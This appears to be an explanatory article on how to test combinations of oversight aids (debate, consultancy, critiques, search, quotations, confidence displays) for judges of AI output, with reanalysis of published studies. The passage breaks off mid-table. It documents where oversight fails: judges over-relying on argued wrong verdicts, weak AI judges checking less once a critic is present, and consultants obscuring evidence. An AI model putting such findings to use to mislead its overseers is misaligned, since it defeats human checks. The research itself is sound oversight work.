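# Testing oversight aids in combination: factorial designs and one-at-a-time ablations

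## Oversight aids and the two ways of testing them

An oversight aid is anything a judge receives to help assess an AI system's output, such as a critique of it, a debate about it, a search tool or a confidence score. The judge decides whether the output is right or acceptable, and can be a person or an AI model weaker than the one that produced it.

Researchers have mostly tested these aids one at a time, comparing one aid with no aid or with a rival aid. In practice, a judge would more likely have several at once, and the effect of a package (a set of aids chosen for use together) may differ from the sum of its aids' separate effects. Two aids may catch the same errors, one may distract from the other, or one may work only when the other is present. Tests of combinations can detect these interactions, but they take more conditions and more planning. Anyone who designs or relies on such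 a study therefore needs to know when testing combinations is worth the extra work.

### Why a judge needs help

AI developers train their models partly on human ratings, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which pushes a model towards the answers people rate highly. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, point out that this method relies on people being able to tell whether an answer is correct. When they can't, training rewards whatever looks correct. The same problem arises after training, when somebody has to decide whether to accept a piece of code or a literature review that would take days to redo. Researchers call this the problem of scalable oversight, which *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes as the question of how a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger AI system.

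The value of an oversight aid can depend on who is judging, even when it is the only aid used. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people which of two statements about an unfamiliar technology was true, and arranged for roughly half of them to start from a mistaken general belief about it. In the debate experiment, people initially chose correctly 41.3% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. After they read a debate between two AI systems, their accuracy rose to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain (p = .028). Results were mixed when AI models were the judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance (p = .068).

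### What the judge sees

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and the judge reads the exchange and picks one. Proponents hope that if one system makes a false claim, the other will be able to refute it. Carro and colleagues gave each debater three turns of at most 100 words. The debaters wrote at the same time, because earlier work had found that judges can favour whoever speaks second.

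In consultancy, a single AI system argues for one answer while the judge questions it. Experimenters often assign that answer at random, so half the time the consultant argues for something false. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* reviews several experiments in which judges do worse under consultancy than under debate. In the experiments with humans, many errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues object that consultancy is a weak comparison for debate, since hearing both sides every time is bound to be better than hearing only the wrong side half the time. Their own small experiment (100 questions, a single judge model) measured how much more an AI system gains by arguing for the true answer than for the false one. On this measure, consultancy did worse than giving the judge no AI argument at all. Consultancy counts as an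 aid because the judge receives it, whether or not it helps.

A critique is a text that lists faults in the output, and the judge sees it next to that output. It may be written by the model that produced the output or by another model. The main difference between a critic and a debater is that a critic doesn't have to defend a rival answer, though the distinction isn't sharp. The critic in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) is closer to a verifier than to an advocate. The consultancy condition in that study has no critic, so going from consultancy to debate is similar to adding a critique.

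A judge with tool access can check claims by searching the web, running the code or using a calculator. It matters who has the tool. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues gave a calculator to the arguing AI system but not to the judge, in order to widen the gap in ability between them. That setup is reasonable to study, but it makes the judge's task harder and doesn't show what a judge could do with a calculator.

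An evidence display shows the judge the material behind an answer, such as quoted passages beside the claims they support or the log of a test run. The judge does not have to search for this material, but someone else, often the AI system under assessment, has chosen what the judge looks at.

A confidence display shows how sure the AI system is of its answer, as a number or a phrase. This differs from the judge's own confidence, which Carro and colleagues collected on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after each debate. The display is useful only to the extent that answers shown with higher confidence are more likely to be correct. Showing high confidence in a wrong answer can lead to over-reliance, which means accepting an AI system's wrong answer.

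### Factors, cells and effects

A factor is anything the experimenter varies, and its levels are the settings it can take. For an oversight aid, the levels are usually off and on. With debate, "off" could mean that the judge sees only the answer or that the judge gets consultancy instead, and these give different estimates of how much debate helps.

A cell is one combination of levels, such as critique on and search off. A full factorial design tests every cell. *MCMTC*, a framework for planning trials of digital health programmes, gives a simple example in which investigators cross daily text-message prompts (on or off) with weekly online sessions (on or off) and randomise 400 people among the four conditions. Each extra on/off factor doubles the number of cells, so k aids make 2^k cells. A fractional factorial design tests only a chosen subset of cells, so some effects cannot be separated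 from one another.

Factorial designs come from agriculture. Speed (1990), in *Introduction to "The Arrangement of Field Experiments"*, recounts that in 1926 the director of the Rothamsted research station in England advised experimenters to ask only one question at a time. Fisher (1926), the station's statistician, replied in *The arrangement of field experiments* that this view was "wholly mistaken". Yates (1935), in *Complex Experiments*, later described the designs used at Rothamsted and followed Fisher in calling them factorial.

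Two aids, A and B, are enough to define the quantities that matter. Y is the judges' average score in a cell, such as the percentage of outputs they assess correctly. The first digit after Y shows whether A is on (1) or off (0), and the second shows the same for B, so Y10 is the score with A on and B off.

A simple effect is the effect of switching one aid on while the other stays at one stated setting. Aid A has two of them:

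- with B off: Y10 − Y00
- with B on: Y11 − Y01

The main effect of A is the average of the two:

- ½ [(Y10 − Y00) + (Y11 − Y01)]

The interaction is the amount by which the effect of A changes when B is switched on:

- (Y11 − Y01) − (Y10 − Y00) = Y11 − Y10 − Y01 + Y00

Swapping A and B doesn't change the last formula, so the pair has a single interaction. If the interaction is zero, the gain from using both aids equals the sum of the gains from each alone. The combined gain is less than that sum if the interaction is negative and more if it is positive.

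Yates worked through a real case, a trial of nitrogen and potash on peas. The total yields over six plots per cell were 317.3 with neither, 365.1 with nitrogen, 307.5 with potash and 327.1 with both. Nitrogen alone therefore added 47.8, but in the presence of potash it added only 19.6. The main effect of nitrogen is the average, 33.7, and the interaction is 19.6 − 47.8 = −28.2. Anyone who had tested the two fertilisers separately and added up the results would have expected 355.3 from the pair, and would have been 28.2 too high. (Whether a gap of that size is more than plot-to-plot luck is a separate calculation.)

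Published interactions are not all on the same scale. Yates halves the interaction, so he reports −14.1 for the peas, and many textbooks and programs follow him. Others use the full difference, as *CONCORD-Rec* (2026) does in a test of the components of a recommendation system. A reported interaction of 5 points can therefore mean either 5 or 10 in the terms used here.

### Add-one and leave-one-out

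A one-at-a-time test skips some of the cells and comes in two forms. An add-one test starts from a baseline with every aid off, and each further condition adds a single aid to that baseline. A leave-one-out test, which machine-learning researchers call an ablation, starts from the full set, and each further condition removes a single aid from it. In psychotherapy research, Watkins and Newbold (2020), in *Factorial Designs Help to Understand How Psychological Therapy Works*, call these additive and dismantling studies.

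Terminology varies. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, a tutorial for engineering students, uses "add-one-in" for adding components cumulatively, so the second is tested with the first already in place. The credit each component receives can then depend on the order in which they are added. In an add-one test as defined here, each aid is added on its own to the same baseline, which has no aids.

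With two aids, both tests measure the judge's performance with each aid alone (Y10 and Y01). The add-one test also measures performance with no aid (Y00) but not with both aids (Y11), and the leave-one-out test does the reverse. Two invented examples show how much the missing measurement can matter.

Suppose judges assess 100 answers and get 60 right without help. Another 15 answers contain an invented citation that unaided judges fail to notice. A critique would point out that the cited paper does not exist, and a search tool would let the judges discover this themselves. Either aid alone brings them to 75, and so do both together, because the remaining 25 answers are wrong in ways that neither aid exposes.

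Now suppose judges use debate and search on a different set of answers, where they again start at 60. With debate alone, they hear the debaters contradict each other on a point of fact but can't look it up, so they have to guess. With search alone, they don't know which of fifty facts to look up. In both cases the score stays at 60. With both aids, judges learn from the debate which fact is disputed and use search to check it, and the score rises to 80.

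| Invented example | Neither aid | First only | Second only | Both | Add-one: gain from each | Leave-one-out: loss from removing each | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critique and search (duplicates) | 60 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 15 | 0 | −15 |
| Debate and search (only work together) | 60 | 60 | 60 | 80 | 0 | 20 | +20 |

In the critique-and-search case, a team that runs the leave-one-out test finds that removing either aid does not lower accuracy. If it concludes that both are useless and removes both, accuracy falls from 75 to 60. A team that runs the add-one test finds that each aid adds 15 points, so it expects an accuracy of 90 from the pair but gets 75. Both teams measured correctly. The main effect of each aid, 7.5 points, is just as misleading if read alone, because each aid adds 15 points without the other and nothing with it.

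The same thing happens outside oversight. *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (2026) proves that when leave-one-out is used to decide which training examples are worth keeping, it gives every example a value of exactly zero if at least two examples cover each kind of case.

For debate and search, the add-one test leads to the wrong decision. It shows two worthless aids, so the team discards a pair that together adds 20 points. The leave-one-out test leads to the right decision, which is to keep both, but for a partly wrong reason. It shows each aid contributing 20 points, and two independent aids that each added 20 would produce the same three scores. A team that assumed the aids were independent would infer that its judges score 40 unaided, when they actually score 60. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) avoided one-at-a-time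 tests of four add-ons for an AI agent that sets up physics simulations, on the grounds that if two components help only in combination, neither adding nor removing them one at a time will reveal it. The study instead ran eight of the sixteen possible combinations.

All four mistakes arise because the experimenter has no data for one cell and must estimate it by assuming that the aids' effects add together. In the add-one test, the estimate of Y11 is Y10 + Y01 − Y00, and in leave-one-out, the estimate of Y00 is Y10 + Y01 − Y11. In both cases, the true value minus the estimate is exactly the interaction, Y11 − Y10 − Y01 + Y00.

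Watkins and Newbold describe a well-known study that had this problem. Jacobson and colleagues gave depressed patients one of three treatments: the whole of cognitive behavioural therapy, the therapy without its work on deep-seated beliefs, or only its behavioural part, which gets patients active again. The three groups, of 50 patients each, did not differ significantly. Every group received the behavioural part, so the study could not show what that part contributes or what the other parts do without it, though some observers concluded that the behavioural part alone was enough. The study tested only three of the eight possible combinations of the three parts. Its groups were also small. By one estimate, a trial would need 274 patients per group to detect the smallest difference that matters clinically, so the result is weak evidence even that the three treatments work equally well.

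Testing an aid at one fixed setting of everything else is also risky because that setting may later change. Yates imagined one experimenter who tests fertilisers on the best available variety of a crop while another finds a better variety. The fertiliser results then apply to a variety that nobody will grow, and the first experimenter can only say that the new one will probably respond in much the same way. Someone who measures how much critiques help judges without a search tool has the same problem if the judges later get one.

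One-at-a-time testing can still be a reasonable choice. Krishnamachari acknowledges that it cannot detect interactions but calls it the right starting point when there are many parameters and little time. The choice depends a lot on the number of aids. With two, either kind of one-at-a-time test already covers three of the four cells, and the full factorial adds one. With three, an add-one test and a leave-one-out test together cover all eight. With six, the two tests together need 14 cells and the full factorial needs 64. Counting cells overstates the extra work, though, because every judgment in a factorial helps to estimate the effect of every aid. Yates made the same point about field plots, each of which he could use twice, once for the variety and once for the fertiliser. The extra cells protect against an error exactly as large as the interaction, so the case for running them depends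 heavily on how large the interactions between real oversight aids turn out to be.

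## Whether explanations, sources and confidence displays add up

Very few experiments have measured an interaction between two displays, because most of those that try several displays leave out a cell needed to calculate it. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, included every cell. They gave 308 people eight factual questions with two possible answers each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer that the researchers had prepared with ChatGPT and Perplexity and attributed to a fictitious AI system called Theta. They varied whether the answer was right, whether a paragraph of explanation followed it, and whether three links to sources followed it. This 2×2×2 design has eight cells, and each person answered one question in every cell (a within-subjects design).

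### Explanations beside sources

The table shows the percentage of people who answered correctly. Theta was right half the time, so the last column is the plain average of the two before it.

| What came with Theta's answer | Theta right | Theta wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2 | 21.8 | 44.5 |
| Explanation | 78.2 | 17.2 | 47.7 |
| Sources | 73.4 | 31.8 | 52.6 |
| Both | 79.9 | 23.1 | 51.5 |
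| Effect of an explanation without sources | +11.0 | −4.6 | +3.2 |
| Effect of an explanation beside sources | +6.5 | −8.7 | −1.1 |
| Interaction | −4.5 | −4.1 | −4.3 |

(The scores are low because Kim and colleagues kept only questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot had answered correctly.)

On average, an explanation adds 3.2 points when judges have no sources and subtracts 1.1 points when they do, so the interaction is −4.3 points. Sources alone add 8.1 points. If the two gains added up, giving judges both aids would add 11.3 points over giving them neither, but it adds only 7.0. Taken literally, these figures mean that anyone who already gives judges sources should leave the explanation out.

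The data are too thin to support that conclusion. Treating all the judgments as independent, the standard error of the interaction is about 3.4 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −11 to +2. That range includes zero, but an interaction of −11 would more than cancel what the sources add. Three hundred people is a large sample for this kind of experiment, but estimating an interaction precisely takes far more data than estimating a main effect. In their own models, Kim and colleagues found no significant interaction between explanations and sources on accuracy or on how often people agreed with Theta.

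The agreement figures still show how the two displays differ. Averaged over right and wrong answers, an explanation raised agreement with Theta by almost the same amount without sources (from 72.7% to 80.5%, or 7.8 points) as with them (from 70.8% to 78.4%, or 7.6 points). People agreed with Theta more when they saw an explanation, which helped them when Theta was right and hurt them when it was wrong. Sources were more valuable because they raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones. These changes were 6.2 and 10.0 points without an explanation, and shrank to 1.7 and 5.9 points with one.

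One possible reason is that people who have an explanation are less likely to check the links. When Theta was right, people clicked on at least one source in 25.0% of cases with an explanation and 28.2% without. When it was wrong, the rates were 22.1% and 27.9%, though this difference could be chance (p = .086). Most people (189 of 308) never clicked a link in any of the four questions that had them. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked got 37.0% right, still a minority, and people who didn't got 24.2%. People chose whether to click, so some of that gap may be because more careful people click more. All of the links were real and relevant, which is better than many AI systems provide.

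The choice of package depends more on how often the AI system is right than on this interaction. If Theta had been right nine times out of ten and people had behaved the same way, their accuracy would have been 62.7% with neither display, 69.2% with sources, 72.1% with an explanation and 74.2% with both. Showing both would then be best, even though the interaction would still be about −4. Sources alone and the two displays together give the same accuracy when the AI system is right about 57% of the time. These calculations assume that people don't change how much they check as the system gets more reliable, which seems unlikely.

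Explanations and sources interacted significantly in what people reported. People rated how confident they were in their answer, how well Theta had justified its own, and how useful the response was for deciding, and said whether they would ask a follow-up question. On all four measures, the two displays together had less effect than the sum of their separate effects. For instance, when Theta was right, an explanation raised the justification rating by 2.94 points on a seven-point scale without sources and by 1.54 points with them.

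Some of this shortfall arises because the rating scale stops at 7. If the separate gains had added up, the average justification rating with both displays would have been 7.39. The usefulness rating has the same problem. The confidence interaction is easier to believe because adding the gains would have given 6.21, which is within the scale, and people reported 5.83. But it concerns how sure people felt, not how often they were right. When Theta was wrong and gave both an explanation and sources, people rated their confidence at 5.61 out of 7 and were right 23.1% of the time.

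Kim and colleagues use "main effect" differently. The baseline in their model is a right answer with no explanation and no sources, so their "main effect" of an explanation is a simple effect, the effect of adding one when Theta is right and gives no sources. Their interaction coefficient also applies only to right answers.

A larger, later experiment in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reused the task but did not repeat the test. In it, 604 people answered the same kind of questions with Theta's help, but every response had an explanation and none had sources. The researchers varied whether the answer was right and whether the explanation contradicted itself. The second factor matters because some wrong explanations are much easier for a judge to detect than others. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, three of the twelve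 explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. People answered correctly 30.3% of the time with the contradictory explanations and 16.7% of the time with the consistent ones.

In an older experiment, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) also tested all four combinations of a similar pair of aids, but they did not calculate the interaction. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, they asked people to decide whether claims about topics such as Neptune's moons were true. One group saw only the claim. The other groups also saw ten passages retrieved from Wikipedia, an explanation that ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) had written from those passages, or both. Each group had 16 people, who judged 20 claims each. Accuracy was 59% with the claim alone, 73% with passages and 74% with an explanation.

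Whether the explanation reached the right verdict made an enormous difference:

| What people saw | Explanation right | Explanation wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61 | 49 |
| Explanation | 87 | 35 |
| Passages | 79 | 54 |
| Both | 87 | 43 |

(People in the "claim only" and "passages" groups saw no explanation. Their scores are for the same claims.)

When the explanation was right, it added 26 points alone and 8 alongside the passages, an interaction of −18 points. When it was wrong, it subtracted 14 points alone and 11 alongside the passages, an interaction of +3. ChatGPT's explanations were right for 78% of the claims, and weighting the two cases accordingly gives an interaction of about −13 points. The standard error is about 6 if calculated from the spread between people that Si and colleagues report. With right and wrong explanations weighted equally, as in Kim and colleagues' experiment,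 an explanation adds 6 points alone and subtracts 1.5 alongside the passages. The corresponding figures in that experiment were +3.2 and −1.1.

The similarity is encouraging, but three things limit what can be concluded from the −13. Adding up was impossible for right explanations, because 79 plus 26 is more than 100%. ChatGPT also wrote its explanations from the same passages that people saw, so the two aids necessarily overlapped. Its explanations were right 80.4% of the time when the passages contained all the evidence and 67.6% when they did not. Explanations drawn from another source might have overlapped less. Finally, the baselines differed. Si and colleagues' explanations included ChatGPT's verdict, which nobody in the other two groups saw, while every response in Kim and colleagues' experiment included Theta's answer. Si and colleagues' interaction is therefore partly due to the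 verdict.

The researchers concluded that combining explanations with passages offers no complementary benefit over passages alone, because the combination was not significantly better than either aid in pairwise comparisons. With 16 people per group, such comparisons would miss quite large gains. The time people took is more persuasive evidence. They spent 1.0 minute per claim with an explanation, 2.5 minutes with passages and 2.7 with both. An explanation therefore saved time only if it replaced the passages, which is when people were most likely to be misled by it.

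### Quotations, verdicts and confidence

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, compared nine displays with no display at all in a study at Google DeepMind. Crowd workers judged whether single sentences from replies by Gemini, Google's AI system, were factually accurate, a task closer to a real oversight job than a quiz is. To help them, the researchers trained another model to split a sentence into claims, search the web, pick out quotations, write its reasoning and give a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded the runs with formatting errors, and took the most common verdict. They used the share of runs that agreed with this verdict as the model's confidence.

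Each step produced a separate piece of text, so the researchers could show workers some pieces and hide others. Each display had its own group of about 72 people. The main analysis covers 280 sentences on which the model's confidence was 62% or less. People have the most to contribute on these sentences, and the model's verdict was right on only 60.5% of them.

The best display showed search results and the selected quotations, without reasoning, verdict or confidence. Workers who saw it got 73.3% right, significantly more than unaided workers (p = .023). None of the other eight displays produced a significant gain.

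The size of that gain depends on the baseline. The paper gives unaided accuracy as 69.3% in a figure caption but 67.3% in the statistical appendix. The lower number looks correct. Unaided workers were right in 71.3% of cases where the model's verdict was right and 61.5% of cases where it was wrong. Weighting those figures by the shares of right and wrong verdicts (60.5% and 39.5%) gives 67.4%, so the gain is probably about 6 points rather than 4.

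Over-reliance explains why showing more did not help more. Jain and colleagues say that a display causes over-reliance if workers do worse with it than without it on sentences where the model's verdict is wrong. Workers shown quotations, reasoning and the verdict got 86% right where the verdict was right, about 15 points above unaided workers. Their overall accuracy was 69.8%, which implies about 45% where the verdict was wrong, some 16 points below unaided workers. The gains and losses nearly cancelled. Workers shown only search results and quotations got 79.3% right where the verdict was right, which was also better than unaided workers, and 64.0% where it was wrong, which was no worse.

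One display showed two complete outputs side by side that argued for opposite verdicts, as in a one-turn debate. It caused no detectable over-reliance, but it also didn't help workers when the model was right, and their overall accuracy was 64.9%. Jain and colleagues suspect that many people ignored it because it contained twice as much text as the next longest display. Si and colleagues had tested a similar display, with arguments for and against each claim. Compared with a single explanation, it raised accuracy from 35% to 56% where that explanation was wrong and lowered it from 87% to 73% where that explanation was right.

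### Which comparisons the nine displays allow

Search results, quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence could each be on or off, which makes 32 combinations. Jain and colleagues tested only a few of these, and some elements always appeared together. We can estimate what quotations add to search results (73.3% against 68.7%), but because quotations never appeared without search results, we can't estimate their effect alone or, therefore, the interaction between the two. Reasoning never appeared without quotations because it cites them.

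Four of the displays form a complete two-by-two design. All four show the verdict. One shows nothing else, one adds confidence, one adds quotations and reasoning, and one adds all three. These four cells are enough to check the paper's conclusion that workers tend to over-rely when a verdict comes with some other element.

That conclusion rests on the finding that a verdict with confidence made workers significantly worse on sentences the model got wrong (p = .042), while a verdict alone did not. But a significant effect in one condition and a non-significant effect in another do not prove that the effects differ. In the paper's statistical model, the loss was 0.356 on the log-odds scale for a verdict with confidence and between 0.172 and 0.343 for a verdict alone. The two therefore differ by at most 0.184, and the standard error of such a difference is about 0.18, so adding confidence to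 a verdict may have had no effect.

When quotations and reasoning accompanied the verdict, the loss was 0.768, more than two standard errors from the loss with the verdict alone. So half of the paper's conclusion holds up well, namely that a wrong verdict misled workers more when it came with an argument. The four cells give an estimated interaction between confidence and the quotations with reasoning of +0.15 to +0.32, with a standard error of about 0.25. These estimates are too imprecise to provide evidence for an interaction or against a fairly large one.

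The same mistake is easy to make with the best display, which combined quotations with search results. It beat the baseline significantly, while search results alone did not. When Jain and colleagues compared the two displays directly, though, the difference was not significant. The quotations may account for the improvement, but these results don't establish that they do.

The study also used a two-by-two design to test the best display, quotations with search results, with and without a bonus. Some workers could earn a bonus equal to an hour's pay if at least 80% of their ratings were correct. The display added 6.0 points without the bonus (67.3% to 73.3%) and 3.5 points with it (68.9% to 72.4%), and only the first gain was significant. Jain and colleagues write that the bonus reduced the benefit of assistance. The interaction is −2.5 points, and on the log-odds scale it is slightly smaller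 than its standard error, so better-motivated workers may have needed the display less or may have benefited just as much. The two groups with both a display and a bonus also did their work a week after the others.

The general rule is to calculate the difference between the two effects and its uncertainty. Careful papers with long statistical appendices can still miss this step, as each of these comparisons shows.

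### Practice, and sharing the work with the model

The display that worked best stopped helping once workers had more experience. Jain and colleagues later recruited again from the same pool, many of whose members had by then done a lot of fact-checking. Unaided accuracy on the 280 difficult sentences had risen from 67.3% to 74.1%, slightly higher than less practised workers had reached with the best display. Quotations with search results now made no significant difference, and the display with every element significantly lowered accuracy, to 70.0% (p = .004).

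Whether practice changed the effect of a display is again a question about an interaction, and the answer differs between the two displays. For quotations with search results, the estimated benefit fell from 0.308 to 0.084 on the log-odds scale, with standard errors of 0.136 and 0.183, so the drop is no larger than its own standard error. The comparison is also rough, because the second figure comes from a slightly larger set of sentences and from majority votes. The estimate for the full display went from slightly above the baseline to 0.317 below it (standard error 0.110). That change is about twice its standard error, so the evidence for it is stronger but not conclusive.

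Practice also wasn't randomly assigned. The later round happened at a different time, workers could take part in several conditions, and those who kept returning may have been better at the job. Still, tests on newcomers seem to be a poor guide to how well aids will work for a team that employs the same judges for a year.

The study also combined human and AI ratings, another way of using two aids at once. The model was right on 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences, against 75.1% for an individual unaided worker. Jain and colleagues used the model's rating for every sentence on which its confidence was above 62%, and the majority vote of several workers for the remaining 280. Accuracy rose to 89.3%, because people did better than the model where its confidence was low. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off on the same sentences they used for scoring, so the gain may be a bit smaller on new ones.

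With quotations and search results displayed, the combination reached 91.3% on those 280 sentences. Sharing the work added 1.6 points and the display appeared to add another 2.0, but some of that 2.0 must be practice, because the unaided votes came from the first round and the aided votes came from a later one open to everyone who had taken part before. In the last round, where aided and unaided workers did the task over the same period, the combination was right on 90.5% of sentences with the display and 90.3% without it.

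Sharing the work between the model and people also changes which displays are worth using. People get the sentences on which the model is least reliable, so they see far more wrong verdicts than they would in a random sample. A display that shows the verdict might be harmful on these sentences even if it is fine on the full set. Anyone who plans to filter cases by confidence should test displays on the cases that people will review.

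### Confidence beside explanations

Researchers have been comparing confidence displays with explanations for longer, but mostly as alternatives to each other. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) had people predict from census data whether somebody earned more than $50,000 a year, then choose whether to switch to an AI model's prediction. The first experiment crossed three factors, with 72 people in eight cells: whether people saw the model's confidence, whether they saw its prediction before choosing, and whether the model lacked a piece of information that they had.

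The confidence display worked as intended in one respect. People switched to the model more when its confidence was above 80%, whether or not they could see its prediction. Their accuracy did not improve, though. The cases on which the model was unsure were also hard for people, who did worse than the model at every level of confidence, so knowing when to distrust it gave them nothing better to fall back on. The display might do more for judges who know things the model doesn't. (Zhang and colleagues tried to arrange this with the missing piece of information, but it made little difference.)

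A second experiment tested explanations with only nine people, who saw a bar chart of how much each attribute had contributed to the prediction. They switched no more often than people who had neither aid. Nobody saw both the chart and the confidence score, so the two experiments together amount to an add-one test. Because the second experiment had so few people, even the separate effect of the explanation is uncertain.

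Zhang and colleagues also warn that accuracy can be a misleading measure of success. In an earlier experiment by Lai and Tan on spotting deception, the AI model was right 87% of the time and unaided people 51%. Explanations raised people's accuracy by making them accept the model's answer more often, whether it was right or wrong. When a model is that much more accurate than people, any aid that increases acceptance will look effective.

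Papantonis and Belle (2023), in *Why not both?*, did show people confidence and explanations together. They used a similar income task with 112 people in four groups. The first group saw only the model's prediction. The second also saw its confidence, the third also saw how reliable the model was for each type of prediction, and the fourth saw all of this plus explanations. Comparing the last two groups can show what explanations add to the rest, but no group had explanations without confidence, so how the two interact remains unknown.

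Once people had the model's confidence, adding explanations did not raise accuracy further. Papantonis and Belle note that an earlier study by Bansal and colleagues found the same. Explanations did improve people's understanding of the model. When asked which attribute had mattered most for a particular prediction, 64.3% of the group with explanations answered correctly and nobody in the other groups did. Papantonis and Belle call this a complementary effect, which is fair in the ordinary sense that one aid improves accuracy and the other improves understanding. It isn't an interaction, since explanations might have improved understanding just as much without the confidence score. The comparison also slightly favours the explanation group, because its members had to answer at least two of three questions about explanations correctly to be included, and the other groups had no such test.

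Recent studies are often factorial, but the second factor tends to be the AI system's correctness or certainty rather than another aid. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compares displays that mark uncertainty for a whole answer, for each relation within it or for each token (a word or piece of a word), and tests whether their effects depend on whether the answer is right. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which about 200 people received an explanation of the AI system's uncertainty, an explanation of its verdict or no explanation. The type of explanation had no detectable effect on people's confidence in their decisions. They were more confident when the system's certainty was high than when it was low, but that comparison doesn't show the effect of adding or removing a confidence display.

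*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) comes closer by analyzing confidence and explanations together in cooperative question answering between people and AI. The AI's confidence was a weak predictor of whether people switched to its answer, though how weak depended substantially on explanation quality. Explanations that pointed to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching by 12%. This hints at a real interaction between the two. However, the analysis compares better and worse explanations in fairly natural decisions, while a designer choosing a package of aids needs to know the effect of including an explanation at all.

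The effect of a single aid can vary so much between tasks that even a well-measured interaction might not carry over to another kind of work. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) added either an explanation or a set of probabilities to an AI prediction, never both. They used visual puzzles and logic questions from the American law school admission test, and the AI was always right 60% of the time. On the logic questions, an AI-written explanation raised accuracy from 48.5% to 72.5%, while probabilities did not raise it (47.0%). On the puzzles, no addition made a significant difference, and the explanation added at most 3.5 points. The two tasks used different AI models and only 20 people per group, but a gap of more than 20 points is hard to attribute to chance. It is also several times larger than the interaction between explanations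 and sources in Kim and colleagues' experiment.

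## Whether debate, critiques and tool access add up

The value of debate varies just as much, depending on which AI models argue and which one judges. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal compared debate with consultancy in five pairings of a stronger debater model and a weaker judge model. One copy of the debater, the proposer, answers a programming problem or a logic puzzle and then defends its answer. In debate, a second copy, the critic, agrees or disagrees with the answer and gives reasons.

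The study scores judges by macro-F1, the average of F1 for right answers and F1 for wrong answers. For right answers, F1 is 2 × hits ÷ (2 × hits + misses + false alarms), where a hit is a right answer that the judge accepts. F1 for wrong answers is calculated the same way. A judge that accepts everything scores badly even if most answers are right. The table also gives ordinary error rates, which are easier to interpret.

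| Debater and judge | Task | Judge errors, consultancy (%) | Judge errors, debate (%) | Gain in macro-F1 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 19.5 | 12.1 | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 19.2 | 8.3 | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 30.3 | 19.3 | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 18.1 | 16.9 | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 23.6 | 22.4 | −0.2 |

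Debate helped a lot in three pairings and hardly at all in two, although the data on those two only rule out gains larger than about 3 to 5 points. This is an interaction between debate and the pairing, and a direct comparison confirms it. On the programming problems, debate gained 12.6 points more with the larger Qwen pairing than with gpt-oss (95% confidence interval roughly 8 to 17, treating the two gains as independent).

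Part of the 14.0-point difference came from the judge's prompt, which told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and work through its own example. With a simpler prompt, the larger Qwen pairing gained 7.3 points from debate and gpt-oss lost 1.6, a difference of 8.9 points, which is still far more than chance would explain.

### Why some pairings gain nothing

A pairing combines a proposer, a critic, a judge and sometimes a task, so we can't tell from the interaction alone which of them matters. Elasky and colleagues think debate helps when the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims.

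In one programming problem, for example, the proposer's program used a test that was too lenient. Working alone, the judge retraced the sample inputs and accepted the program. After the critic pointed out the correct lower limit, the judge derived that limit itself, built a small example that neither debater had used, and rejected the program.

In a gpt-oss debate, the critic correctly warned that a program failed when the input was zero. The judge wrote out a table of checks that wrongly showed the program having a special rule for zero, and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

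Such failures were common in the two pairings that gained nothing. The gpt-oss judge had done some checking of its own in 67–82% of its correct verdicts in the two formats without a critic, but in 16–31% in the two with one. For the smallest Qwen judge, the share fell from 61–67% to 25–53%. These figures come from a single AI reviewer that read the transcripts, and no human checked its work, but the drop for gpt-oss is too large to be explained by how strictly the reviewer counted. An aid can evidently reduce the judge's own effort, as may have happened when people given an explanation clicked on fewer sources.

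In this study, the critic was better than the judge and the judge checked its claims in every pairing where debate helped, and neither was true where debate failed. Because the two conditions always occurred together, these five pairings can't show whether one would be enough. Finding out would require pairing a strong critic with a judge that doesn't check its claims, or a weak critic with a judge that does.

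A later summary by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, puts the dividing line at a threshold in the judge's capability. That is hard to square with the gpt-oss judge, which scored 79.2 on answers alone, well above the 66.1 of the Qwen judge that debate helped. (They were judging different models' answers, so the comparison is rough.)

### Critiques, stronger judges and better prompts

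Elasky and colleagues also gave the larger Qwen pairing's transcripts to a stronger judge, and tried each judge with both prompts. The judge's size and prompt are ways of improving oversight that can be crossed with an oversight aid, though they aren't aids themselves. Together with the presence or absence of the critic's opening statement, they make a complete 2×2×2 design. This is the clearest evidence so far on whether a critique adds to other improvements.

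| Judge and prompt | Macro-F1, answer only | Macro-F1, answer and critique | Gain from critique |
|---|---|---|---|
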